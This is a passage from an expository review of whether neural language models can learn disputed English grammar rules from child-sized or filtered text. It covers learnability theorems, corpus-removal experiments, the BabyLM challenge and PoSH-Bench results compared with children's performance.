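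The amount of text this implies depends on K(μ), which nobody knows. If K(μ) were a million bits, the learner could expect to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35 million binary symbols, or about 720,000 words at 48 bits a word. But Chater and Vitányi note that accurate prediction takes much more than grammar, because what people say also depends on their purposes and on the world. If a program for all of that were 10 billion bits long, the limit would be about 7 billion words. That is more than a hundred times the highest estimate of what a child hears by age five, but a small part of the text on the web.

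Even these figures are of limited use. The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur, so they could be spread over a very long text. It also weights each error by how often the situation arises. A rule that matters once in 10 million sentences contributes almost nothing to the total, so a learner could have it wrong for a very long time and still predict well. This is a serious limitation because the disputed rules are rare.

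Chater and Vitányi also derive a result about judgments of grammaticality. Roughly, the learner accepts any sentence with a probability above zero and rejects the rest. They admit that this does not allow for mistakes in the input, and real speakers do say things like "Am what I doing is worthwhile?" They also acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited data and that no computer could carry out the ideal learner's calculations. In their view, the theorem is an answer to the claim that no amount of positive evidence could ever be enough, but it does not show that a child can learn language from what the child hears.

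Vitányi and Chater, in *Identification of probabilities*, gave a learning algorithm that a computer could run. It almost surely finds the right probabilities if they are on a suitable list and the examples are independent, but nobody knows in advance how large a sample it needs. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that Gold also had a positive result of this type, for streams of examples generated by a certain kind of computable function. They say that, in general, a learner can handle more languages if it has to cope with fewer kinds of stream, but every algorithm they know of that learns all computable languages takes an infeasible amount of time and data.

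The mathematics shows that a learner with limited time and data must favour some hypotheses over others. Kodner and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that it firmly supports the poverty of the stimulus. But Chater and Vitányi's learner also favours some hypotheses, those with short programs, and that preference is not specific to language.

### Producing sentences without identifying the language

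A language model does not have to identify the grammar of English. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's opponent but changed the learner's task to producing a new sentence of the language after each example. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces is correct. They proved that one algorithm can do this for any list of languages that each contain infinitely many sentences, even if the list is endless, as long as the algorithm can check whether a given sentence belongs to a given language on the list.

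One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some start at a first member and run upwards forever, while others run forever in both directions. After seeing 7 and 10, the learner can safely say 13, then 16, then 19, because every sequence in the class that contains 7 and 10 also contains those numbers. The learner never has to find out whether the sequence has a first member, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that no learner could reliably identify the sequence.

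In the general case, a learner can fail if it generates from the first language on the list that fits the examples. A larger language that contains the true one may come earlier on the list, and no example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method instead uses what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step *t*, the learner generates from the last critical language among the first *t*. Only finitely many languages come before the true one, and the examples eventually rule out all of those that do not contain it. From then on, the true language is critical, and any critical language further down the list lies inside it. The learner therefore generates only correct sentences from that point, without ever identifying the true language.

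A learner that only has to produce new, valid sentences may end up producing only a narrow part of the language. For example, suppose we add all strings of b's to every language in Gold's example. Identification is still impossible, but a learner that always produces a longer string of b's than any so far will be right from the start without ever learning anything about the a's. Similarly, a program could generate correct English forever without ever producing the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" A minimal pair tests more than this, because the model has to assign a probability to the rare sentence even if it would never produce it.

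Later papers deal with how much of the language a learner can cover. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proved that, in general, a learner cannot eventually produce all the sentences it hasn't seen and no wrong ones, even if the examples arrive at random. In 2025, Kleinberg and Wei found that a learner can still cover a positive share of the language. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) covers learners that never stop making mistakes and streams of examples that leave out part of the language. Allowing for these omissions brings the theory closer to real text, which never contains every sentence.

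The original theorem also sets no limit on how many examples the learner needs. For a finite set of languages, some fixed number is always enough, which is not true of identification. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a second paper with that main title, worked out how large this number can get. It can be very large when the languages have a large but finite overlap. If the examples so far use up the whole overlap, any new sentence will be wrong for at least one of the languages. For four regular languages over two letters, each recognised by a ten-state machine, the general bound guarantees success after 2^10,000 examples, a number with over 3,000 digits. They prove that bounds of this sort can't be made much lower. For context-free languages, whose grammars allow clauses within clauses without limit, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number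 for every pair. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that human languages overlap like this.

More recent work has removed other unrealistic assumptions. A child does not store every sentence, and *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives a set of three languages on which every learner fails if its only memory is its previous guess. The web now also contains a lot of text written by models. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs about generation, uses the same three languages to study learners that may meet their own earlier output among the examples. Even with unlimited memory, such a learner fails on this set if it chooses without randomness and must name a language from the set that lies wholly inside the true language. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) determines which classes of languages allow generation, including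 classes too large to list, but does not give the number of examples a learner needs.

### From the theorems to a child or the web

Applying either Gold's theorem or Chater and Vitányi's bound to children requires information that the theorems don't supply. For Gold's theorem, one would have to show that the class of grammars children consider fails Angluin's test, and that children must succeed even on streams of sentences chosen to mislead them. For Chater and Vitányi's bound, one would need K(μ) for the speech around a child and a way to tell when errors on rare rules would stop.

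Web-scale text comes closer to the unlimited data that the positive theorems assume. In that much text, the absence of a pattern is very strong evidence that the grammar forbids it, provided people would use the pattern if it were allowed. But a language model is not the ideal learner, so none of these theorems guarantees that its training will find the shortest description of the text, or even a good one. The theorems also leave meaning aside, because they treat a language as a set of strings or as probabilities over strings. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) addresses meaning in a separate theorem. Researchers have to train and test a network to find out whether it will choose the main-clause rule for English questions.

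## Can a rule be learned when every example of it is removed?

Suppose a network trained on ordinary text prefers "Is the man who is tall happy?" to "Is the man who tall is happy?" It may have learned the rule from other kinds of sentences, in which case a child might not need to hear questions like this one either. But the text probably contained some of these questions, and the network's preference alone doesn't show whether it learned from them. One way to find out is to remove them from the text and train the network again.

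### The word-pair episode

Reali and Christiansen (2005) used text that already lacked examples of the rule, so they did not have to delete any. They took 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children under two, none of which was a yes/no question with a relative clause in its subject. From these they calculated how likely each word was to follow another, and used the results to score 100 pairs such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "*Is the lady who there is eating?" The grammatical sentence scored better in 96 pairs. The method did not represent clauses, let alone distinguish main clauses from others, yet it seemed to have solved the standard example of the poverty of the stimulus.

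In *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with nearly the same data, got 87 sentence pairs right, and then looked for the reason. Every grammatical test sentence contained "who is" or "that is" where the ungrammatical one had something like "who there". Those two word pairs explained 80 of the 87 successes. They were common in the adults' speech but never appeared there in a relative clause. All 12 uses of "who is" came from questions like "Who is in there?", and all 23 uses of "that is" came from remarks like "That is a rose."

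So the method worked because English happens to use the same words for different jobs. When Kam and colleagues relabelled "who" and "that" in relative clauses as separate words, as they would be in many languages, the method got 18 pairs right and 37 or so wrong, with the rest tied. It got 49 percent of English questions with "does" right and 32.5 percent of Dutch questions, in which the main verb itself moves to the front. Later researchers have therefore often tested a simple word-sequence model alongside their networks, to see how well a model can do using only such accidents.

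### How a removal experiment works

A removal experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a rule or construction and a body of text.
2. Write a filter, a program that finds the direct evidence for it.
3. Delete every sentence the filter matches, and usually add other text to make up the lost words.
4. Train a new network from scratch. Deleting sentences after training would be useless, because the network has already learned from them.
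5. Test the network on minimal pairs.
6. Train another network on text from which the same number of sentences have gone at random, and compare the two.

The random deletion matters because any network might do a little worse with less or different text. If the filter removes examples of one rule and the network still passes the tests for it, the evidence must have come from other sentences.

There is good reason to expect that a learner could infer the rule for forming questions without seeing examples of it, because other patterns in English, such as subject–verb agreement, also depend on structure. In "The dogs that chase the cat are tired", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "cat" is nearer. A learner that finds it simplest to describe the rest of English in terms of phrases has some reason to describe questions that way too.

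### Questions and other rules

Warstadt (2022) applied this method to the question rule in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*. The filter deleted any sentence that had a question mark or an auxiliary before its subject, and that also had a second auxiliary or an embedded clause. On a sample of sentences with hand-made grammatical analyses, it caught an estimated 99 percent of the direct evidence. Only about half of what it caught was direct evidence, but Warstadt accepted this so that the filter would miss little.

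Warstadt trained 48 networks on between 1 million and 1 billion words. Half trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, and half on film and television subtitles. In each group, half the networks trained on filtered text. The tests included questions without the "who is" cue, such as "Has every book he has ever recommended sold poorly?" versus "*Has every book he ever recommended has sold poorly?"

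When trained on a billion words, the best filtered networks did about as well as the best unfiltered ones, and nearly always better than chance on questions that only the main-clause rule answers correctly. But filtering consistently lowered the average scores of networks trained on books and Wikipedia, though it made little difference for those trained on subtitles. Networks trained on less text often did worse than a model that only tracked sequences of five words. With or without the filter, some scored close to zero on one type of question, as if they were following the first-auxiliary rule.

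Filtering had no visible effect on the networks' BLiMP scores, so the damage seems confined to questions. It may have come from losing the direct evidence, or from losing the many harmless questions the filter deleted by mistake. Warstadt leans towards the second explanation, but didn't train a comparison network on text with an equal number of harmless questions removed at random.

The positive result also depends on training with a billion words, more than sixteen times the highest estimate of what a child hears by age five. By Warstadt's estimate, a billion filtered words still contain around 1,000 questions that contradict the first-auxiliary rule. Ten million unfiltered words contain about the same number, yet networks trained on those did not reject the rule. Warstadt concludes that the number of direct examples isn't the main factor. The comparison rules out a simple threshold in the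 number of examples, but the leftover examples may still have helped, because a network trained on a billion words has learned much more about English in general and may learn more from each example.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 15 grammatical patterns in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. For each pattern, they wrote a filter, removed the matching sentences from English Wikipedia text, and trained new networks on the remaining text. Removing all direct evidence for a pattern generally lowered accuracy only modestly.

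Some of those modest drops are not very informative, however, because the networks had not learned the pattern even from the full text. With that text, Patil and colleagues' networks scored only 53 percent on one kind of reflexive pronoun ("A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", not "herself"), 47 percent on another, and 33 percent on the use of "ever" in questions. Guessing would score 50 percent. Their results on agreement are more informative because the same networks scored around 90 percent on most kinds of agreement.

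### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". The second version is odd, because "a" doesn't usually go with a plural noun. It is also rare. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances of a 100-million-word corpus, or about one in 5,000.

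Misra and Mahowald tested networks on 2,027 new examples that human judges had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass, a network had to score the correct phrase higher than four faulty versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and three that each left out the article, the adjective or the number. They adjusted the scores for how common the individual words were. They put chance at 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A network that ranked all five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 percent of the time, so that is probably the fairer figure.

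Networks trained on the full corpus passed 70 percent of the time. After Misra and Mahowald deleted all 2,448 examples of the construction, networks trained on the remaining text still passed 47 percent of the time, well above either version of chance. Models that only tracked sequences of two or four words scored zero, so the networks were not relying on the kind of accidental pattern that Kam and colleagues found. The networks trained without the examples also learned a restriction on the adjective. People accept "a mere five pencils" far more readily than "a blue five pencils", and these networks showed the same preference.

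For comparison, Misra and Mahowald replaced the deleted phrases with an order that English lacks, as in "five beautiful a days". Networks trained on this text passed only 37 percent of the tests for the invented order, even though it appeared many times in their training text, and about 43 percent of the tests for the real order, which was absent from it. The rest of English evidently fits the real order better.

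To find out which sentences were responsible, they deleted related constructions as well:

| Related construction | Sentences affected | Effect on a network that never saw "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|---|
| "The beautiful five days" and similar phrases | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few days", "a couple bottles" | 55,373 | Large |
| The phrases above, plus "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
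| Enough phrases to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | 571,874 | Large |

Deleting the same amount of text at random, while sparing these constructions, did less damage. The phrase that looks most like the target, "the beautiful five days", hardly mattered. "A few days" and "six months is" both treat a plural quantity as a single thing, as does the "a" in "a beautiful five days". The effect of adjectives after "a" is harder to interpret, because it also appeared in the four-word model and may mostly reflect word order.

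When the 2,448 examples stayed in the training data, deleting related constructions did much less harm. Networks trained with only half the examples generally did better if that half had a wider range of adjectives and nouns.

### Searching for evidence nobody thought of

Misra and Mahowald could test only the related constructions they thought of, and a guess about how one construction affects the learning of another can get even the direction wrong. Children sometimes say "Don't giggle me", and on one theory they stop because they keep hearing "make me giggle" instead. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) describes models trained without the "make" type of sentence. The theory predicts that these models would give the mistaken type a higher probability, but they gave it a lower one, which suggests that the "make"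 sentences had been indirect evidence for the mistake.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ranked every sentence in the training text so that they didn't have to guess. They used the 15 patterns and the filters from Patil and colleagues' experiment, and trained five networks on 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia. The networks differed only in their arbitrary starting numbers.

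The ideal test of a sentence's importance would be to delete it, retrain the network and see what changed, but nobody can afford to do that 2.4 million times. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained network. It compares two lists, each with an entry for every internal number the method tracks. For training sentence *i*, the list gᵢ records how much its surprisal would change if each number changed slightly. The list q does the same for the network's error on a set of minimal pairs, an error that shrinks as the grammatical sentences become more probable than the ungrammatical ones. If the two lists mostly agree, then whatever makes the training sentence less surprising also improves the network's grammar. The score is

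influence of sentence *i* = qᵀBgᵢ / √(gᵢᵀBgᵢ)

B first adjusts for how strongly changes to the network's internal numbers affect its predictions across the whole text, so that changes that would disturb many other predictions count for less. The top line then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line stops a sentence from ranking highly just because all its entries are large.

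For each pattern and network, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that matched the filter. They treated the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5 percent of the text, as the indirect evidence. They deleted them, retrained the network from the same starting values, and tested it on minimal pairs they had not used for the ranking. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same length with similarly common words.

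Deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than the random deletion did for all 15 patterns in all five networks. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for six of the patterns.

| Example | Full text | Random deletion | Indirect evidence deleted | Extra drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress / *dresses crumples | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
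| Craig explored that grocery store / *stores | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 8.6 |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him / *himself | 77.4 | 77.9 | 61.7 | 16.2 |
| Should I ever join? / *I should ever join | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| Only / *Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / *criticized Karen | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |

The largest drops need to be interpreted cautiously, because a network that had simply lost its knowledge of a rule should score around 50 percent, not 4 or 6. These networks consistently preferred the wrong sentence, so the deletion must have made them rely on some other pattern. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that where the networks had barely learned a pattern, the deletion may have shifted preferences tied to BLiMP's sentence templates. The smaller drops for agreement are better evidence about a rule that the networks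 had actually learned.

The deleted sentences helped mainly with the specific pattern they were evidence for. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, whereas removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3. Word overlap with the test was not the main reason the sentences helped. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched each set of test pairs, scores usually fell little more than after a random deletion.

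The influential sentences did share some structure with the removed examples. Dai and colleagues divided each filter into its separate conditions and counted how many of the structural ones a sentence met. One test pair is "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", with "itself" as the wrong ending. The filter for it requires a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun and the subject but no relative clause. Across 11 of the patterns, influential sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, with a range of 1.3 to 62 times. For the other four patterns, the measure could not distinguish influential sentences from random ones.

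Patterns in the same broad linguistic category, such as agreement or the interpretation of pronouns, shared an average of 11.7 percent of their influential sentences, compared with 5.8 percent for patterns in different categories.

Direct examples still matter. Sentences like "There aren't many lights" make up 1.2 percent of the text but 90 of the 100 most influential sentences for their pattern. Dai and colleagues deleted the indirect examples and kept the direct ones, so their experiment shows that indirect evidence contributes to learning. Showing that a network can learn without direct evidence requires deleting the direct examples instead, as Patil and colleagues did.

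### Leaks, definitions and small networks

If a filter misses examples, a network could seem to have learned a rule without them when it had in fact seen some. Misra and Mahowald checked a sample by hand and found that their filter caught 17 of 18 examples. To test whether so few missed examples could teach a construction, they also put 300 of the genuine phrases in the full corpus into an ungrammatical order, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the comparison is not quite fair. The rest of English supports "a beautiful five days", so 300 missed examples of it could teach a network more than 300 examples of an order that nothing else supports. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples had ended up among their indirect evidence.

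Some apparent leaks result from how the filter defines an example of the rule. For the pattern in "that grocery store", the filter deletes a sentence only if the noun is on a list of 450 words from BLiMP. Most people would call "those products" a plain example of the rule, but it counts as indirect evidence because "products" isn't on the list. Three of Dai and colleagues' patterns have filters designed this way, to test whether a network can extend a rule to new words. Leaving out these three patterns would raise the median extra drop from about 12 points to about 17, so the overall result doesn't depend on them.

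Definitions matter even more for the question rule. Warstadt cites an estimate by Mueller and colleagues (2022) of fewer than four direct examples in 100 billion tokens. They counted only questions immediately followed by the matching statement, such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" followed by "The man who is tall is happy." Warstadt objects that the question alone is enough to contradict the first-auxiliary rule, and estimates that such questions make up about 0.1 percent of sentences. That figure is shaky because it rests on two sentences in a hand-checked sample, but at ten words a sentence, a rate of 0.1 percent would give 10 million examples in the same amount of text. Someone using the narrower definition could claim that ordinary web text already has the direct evidence removed.

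Other experiments have found that networks make poor use of indirect evidence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia. A network trained on a sentence in which a "wug" is "painting herself" should prefer "the wug has devoted herself" to "the wug has devoted himself". Networks learned from exact copies of the correct test sentence. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped in only about half of the seven grammatical patterns, even when repeated up to 100 times. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

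This limit is real, but it applies to something slightly different from learning a rule. The network has to discover a fact about one new word, such as its gender, and then apply a rule it may or may not have learned. Oba and colleagues also used artificial labels that look like no English word. When they instead used made-up words with normal spellings and endings, networks got more than 80 percent of the pairs right on three of the patterns before seeing the new words, probably because a final "s" marked the plurals.

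The small size of the networks limits all of these results. Dai and colleagues' networks have 67 million parameters and were trained on the same text 40 times, although the main results come from after 14 to 17 passes. If a filter misses a direct example, the network therefore trains on it many times. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that the same text tends to affect small and large networks in similar ways, but also that the sentences most influential in larger networks share fewer words with the test, so the 4.7 figure may not hold for larger networks.

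Wikipedia also has few questions to learn from. Warstadt's filter removed 5 percent of the words in the self-published books but only 0.6 percent of those in Wikipedia, mainly because an encyclopedia has so little dialogue. The shortage of questions may partly explain why the networks trained only on unfiltered Wikipedia scored 31 percent on pairs like "Should I ever join?" Yang and colleagues have since removed direct evidence from text closer to what children hear.

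## Do models trained on a child's amount of text learn the disputed rules?

Networks trained on a child's amount of text learn a good deal of English grammar, but they do much worse on the rules that linguists argue about, and on some they do no better than guessing. Warstadt's best networks did reliably better than chance on the question rule only after training on a billion words, many times what a young child hears.

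### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best possible language model on a small amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. A new track mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers provide a text of 100 million words, any of which entrants can replace. About 28 million of the words come from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of speech to children, and the rest come from children's books, film subtitles, a simplified Wikipedia and adult conversation.

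Since 2025, the BabyLM Challenge has let a model go through its training text at most ten times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that children do not hear every sentence dozens or hundreds of times, and that the previous year's scores had risen with the number of passes, which favoured teams with more computers.

The usual measure of grammar is BLiMP, on which individual people choose the expected sentence about 90 percent of the time. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared the main studies of this kind and found that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored highest, with 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained it to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the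 words on either side.

But Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) point out in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* that the original GPT-BERT models exceeded the ten-pass limit. A version retrained within the limit scored much lower, and newer models have improved on it only slightly. Gülbahar and colleagues' own model sends each word through the same part of the network repeatedly. The models in Meyer's *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) learn how to split words into tokens as they train.

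| Model | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, original | 81 | 86 |
| GPT-BERT, at most ten passes | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| Gülbahar and colleagues, best model | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Meyer, best model | 68.8 | 78.2 |

Other 2026 entries are in the same range. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English score on the public leaderboard in May was 80.75 percent. In September, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of the leading Strict-Small models, which scored between 67 and 73 percent.

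Under the current rules, the best models trained on 10 million words score about 17 points below people, and the best trained on 100 million score about 9 points below. It is hard to tell how much of GPT-BERT's drop came from the limit on passes, because two-thirds of the original model's text was educational web pages and machine-written textbooks. Extra passes do not always help, since Gülbahar and colleagues got worse results at both dataset sizes when they trained ordinary networks for more than ten passes.

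BLiMP also tests a lot of grammar outside the dispute, such as the agreement in "Mary likes her bike", so a model can score well on the benchmark without knowing how to form a question from a sentence with two auxiliaries.

### Which question rule do the networks prefer?

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) tested the question rule on two networks trained only on text from CHILDES, about 9.6 million words. They used a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and an LSTM, an older type that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

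As Bazin and colleagues describe the experiment, the networks were first trained to turn statements into questions, using only statements for which both rules give the same result. They were then tested on sentences such as "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike." The main-clause rule gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" The correct auxiliary had the lower surprisal in 26 percent of cases for the transformer and 15 percent for the LSTM.

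These networks mostly followed the wrong rule, unlike the children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. The training method may partly explain this. Yang and colleagues note that networks trained to convert one sentence into another tend not to learn the correct rule, and that networks trained in other ways have done better, though mostly on artificial text.

In its first year, BabyLM tested for a similar tendency outside questions. Models learned to label sentences from examples whose labels fitted both a surface rule (does "the" come before "a"?) and a grammatical one (is the main verb in the "-ing" form?). They then labelled sentences for which the two rules gave different labels. Scores run from −1, for always following the surface rule, to 1, for always following the grammatical one. The winning model scored −0.01 with 10 million words and 0.10 with 100 million, and most other entries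 scored below zero.

### Testing the disputed rules directly

PoSH-Bench covers four of the classic cases: question formation, islands, binding and "wanna". Yang and colleagues divided them into nine types, with 500 minimal pairs each. They generated the pairs from templates, using words common in both their child-oriented text and Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues trained three networks of each kind on texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller texts came in two versions, one without the sentences their filter had flagged as direct evidence and one with those sentences put back at their natural rate. The filter targeted only the rules for questions and binding, because they could not identify direct evidence for the others, so the two versions hardly differ for islands and "wanna". A hand check of 1,000 likely candidates for each of these two targeted rules found that the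 filter had missed six examples of direct evidence for binding and none for questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50. The last column is for a model that only tracks sequences of five words.

| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 50 million words, filtered | Transformer, 50 million words, direct evidence included | Five-word model, 10 million words, filtered |
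|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 58.3 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 45.3 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 77.4 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers beat chance on all four rules with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. This is true, but some of the margins are tiny. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the pairs and guesses the rest. It will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so

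*k* = 2 × score − 1.

A score of 55.7 percent on questions is what someone would get by knowing about 11 percent of the answers and guessing the rest at even odds. A score of 52.8 percent on binding corresponds to knowing about 6 percent. Real models' answers don't divide so neatly into knowledge and guesses, but nobody would conclude from scores like these that a child had learned the rule.

Some of the higher scores may not come from grammar. When trained on 10 million words, the five-word model does as well as the transformer on "wanna" and better on questions. Many of the "wanna" pairs are like "When does the happy girl wanna kick the ball?" and "*Who does the happy girl wanna kick the ball?" When the five-word model reaches "wanna", the question word is already out of its range, so its choice can depend only on how common the two openings are. It still gets 77 percent of the "wanna"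 pairs right.

The model's scores are also very unstable. When trained on 50 million words of the filtered text, it got 75 percent on "wanna". It got 6 percent when direct evidence for the other rules was put back, although this changed only about 0.3 percent of the sentences. Because the 500 pairs come from a handful of templates, a small shift in one preference can flip hundreds of answers at once. Yang and colleagues' significance tests treat every pair as independent evidence, which makes weak preferences look more secure than they are.

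### What the averages hide

The transformers' scores vary much more across the nine types than the averages suggest. The last column gives the scores for models trained on the full 100-million-word text, including direct evidence.

| Pair | 10 million, filtered | 50 million, filtered | 100 million, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the man who did read the book leave? / *Did the man who read the book will leave? | 61.5 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
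| Will the man who the boy did see leave? / *Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 54.0 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| Can the man the boy did see explain? / *Did the man the boy see can explain? | 51.5 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / *Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 73.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| What did the girl see that he likes? / *What did the girl see whether he likes? | 93.7 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
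| What did Ruth who helped the girl like? / *What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 37.4 | 41.6 | 65.4 |
| The boy said the girl likes herself / *himself | 61.0 | 79.9 | 91.1 |
| The boy said the girl's dad likes himself / *herself | 44.6 | 50.3 | 55.1 |
| When do you wanna laugh? / *Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 |

The 68 percent average on islands includes scores of 94 percent on one type and 37 percent on another. The 94 percent score is the least convincing, because in many of those pairs the only difference is that the correct sentence has "that" where the other has "whether". "That" is far more common, so a model could score the correct sentence higher without having learned anything about islands. The five-word model gets 77 percent of these pairs right.

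The transformers may have learned a useful shortcut for binding rather than the rule. The score on pairs like "The girl likes herself" rises steadily with more text, while the five-word model stays below chance, but a model could pass those pairs by matching the pronoun to the nearest noun. Half the templates for the other binding type put a misleading noun just before the verb, as in "The man who helped the girl likes himself." A model using this shortcut would get about half of that type right, and the transformers score between 45 and 55 percent on it.

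Questions are the models' clearest failure, because training on more text does not help. In the 100-million-word text, the filter flagged about 25,000 sentences as possible direct evidence for the question rule. With those sentences included in training, transformers averaged 52 percent on questions and LSTMs 45 percent.

The transformers trained on 50 million words scored about 54 percent on questions whether or not the text included direct examples. Since they had not learned the rule in either case, the result does not show that other sentences can replace the direct examples. The result for "wanna" is harder to explain, because scores were ten points lower when examples of the other rules were present. Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering makes "wanna" more prominent among the remaining questions. But the filter removed too few sentences to change its share of those questions much,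 and the scores of the three transformers trained on the filtered 30-million-word text differed from one another by more than ten points.

PoSH-Bench's small networks are useful for finding out how much one kind of learner can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. Their scores don't measure the abilities of the best current systems, which are much larger and were trained on hundreds of thousands of times as much text. GPT-5.4 scored more than 90 percent on each of the nine types when asked which sentence was grammatical.

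### The comparison with children

Yang and colleagues set their networks' scores beside results from earlier experiments with children:

| Rule | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Islands like "*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 67% at age 3 | 78% at age 4 |
| Islands like "*What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" | 55% at 3 to 4 | 93% at 4 to 5 |
| Questions with two auxiliaries | 38% at 3 to 4½ | 80% at 4½ to 6 |
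| Binding | 58% at 4 to 4½ | 89% at 6 to 6½ |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the children's percentages and the networks' scores measure different things. The children produced sentences or acted them out with toys, while the networks compared two written sentences. A child who has to make up a question can go wrong in many ways, so 38 percent is not below chance for a child, though it would be for a network.

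How the scores change is more informative. Children improve a great deal on questions at around four and a half, while the networks do not improve between 10 and 100 million words. Children also go from 55 to 93 percent on the second type of island in about a year, while the transformers are still below chance with 50 million words. On the first type of island, the transformers' scores rise roughly as hoped, and with 50 million words they are above the four-year-olds'. So the networks are not slower than children at everything.

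### Giving the networks a head start

One possible reason for the gap is that children start with preferences that the networks lack. Yang and colleagues added three such preferences to a small transformer, training each version for ten passes over 10 million words.

The mildest was training on an artificial language of nested brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. This teaches no English, but it might bias the network toward nested structure, which English also has when one clause sits inside another.

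The strongest used the grammatical structure of each training sentence. A transformer has a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each earlier word counts when the network processes the current one. The researchers pushed attention towards words that were close in a diagram of the sentence's grammar, even if they were far apart in the sentence. A separate program, the parser spaCy, drew the diagrams. It had learned from sentences that people had analysed by hand, which gave the model a large head start.

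The third imitated a young child's limited memory, on the theory that remembering less makes it easier to notice short phrases first. The network's attention to a word *d* places back shrank by a factor that depended on the number of passes, *t*:

e^(−*d* × 0.6^*t*)

After one pass, the factor for a word ten places back is about 1/400, so the word has almost no effect on the network. After ten passes, the factor is 0.94, so the limit is nearly gone.

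The grammar diagrams gave the best scores on BLiMP and two similar tests, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench, the gains were smaller and depended on the rule. Diagrams helped with binding and questions but not with islands, which improved when bracket practice was combined with the memory limit. So a preference for grammatical structure was not enough for the models to learn all four rules from a child's amount of text. Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each idea, with one set of training settings, so a better version might do more.

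### What would realistic input look like?

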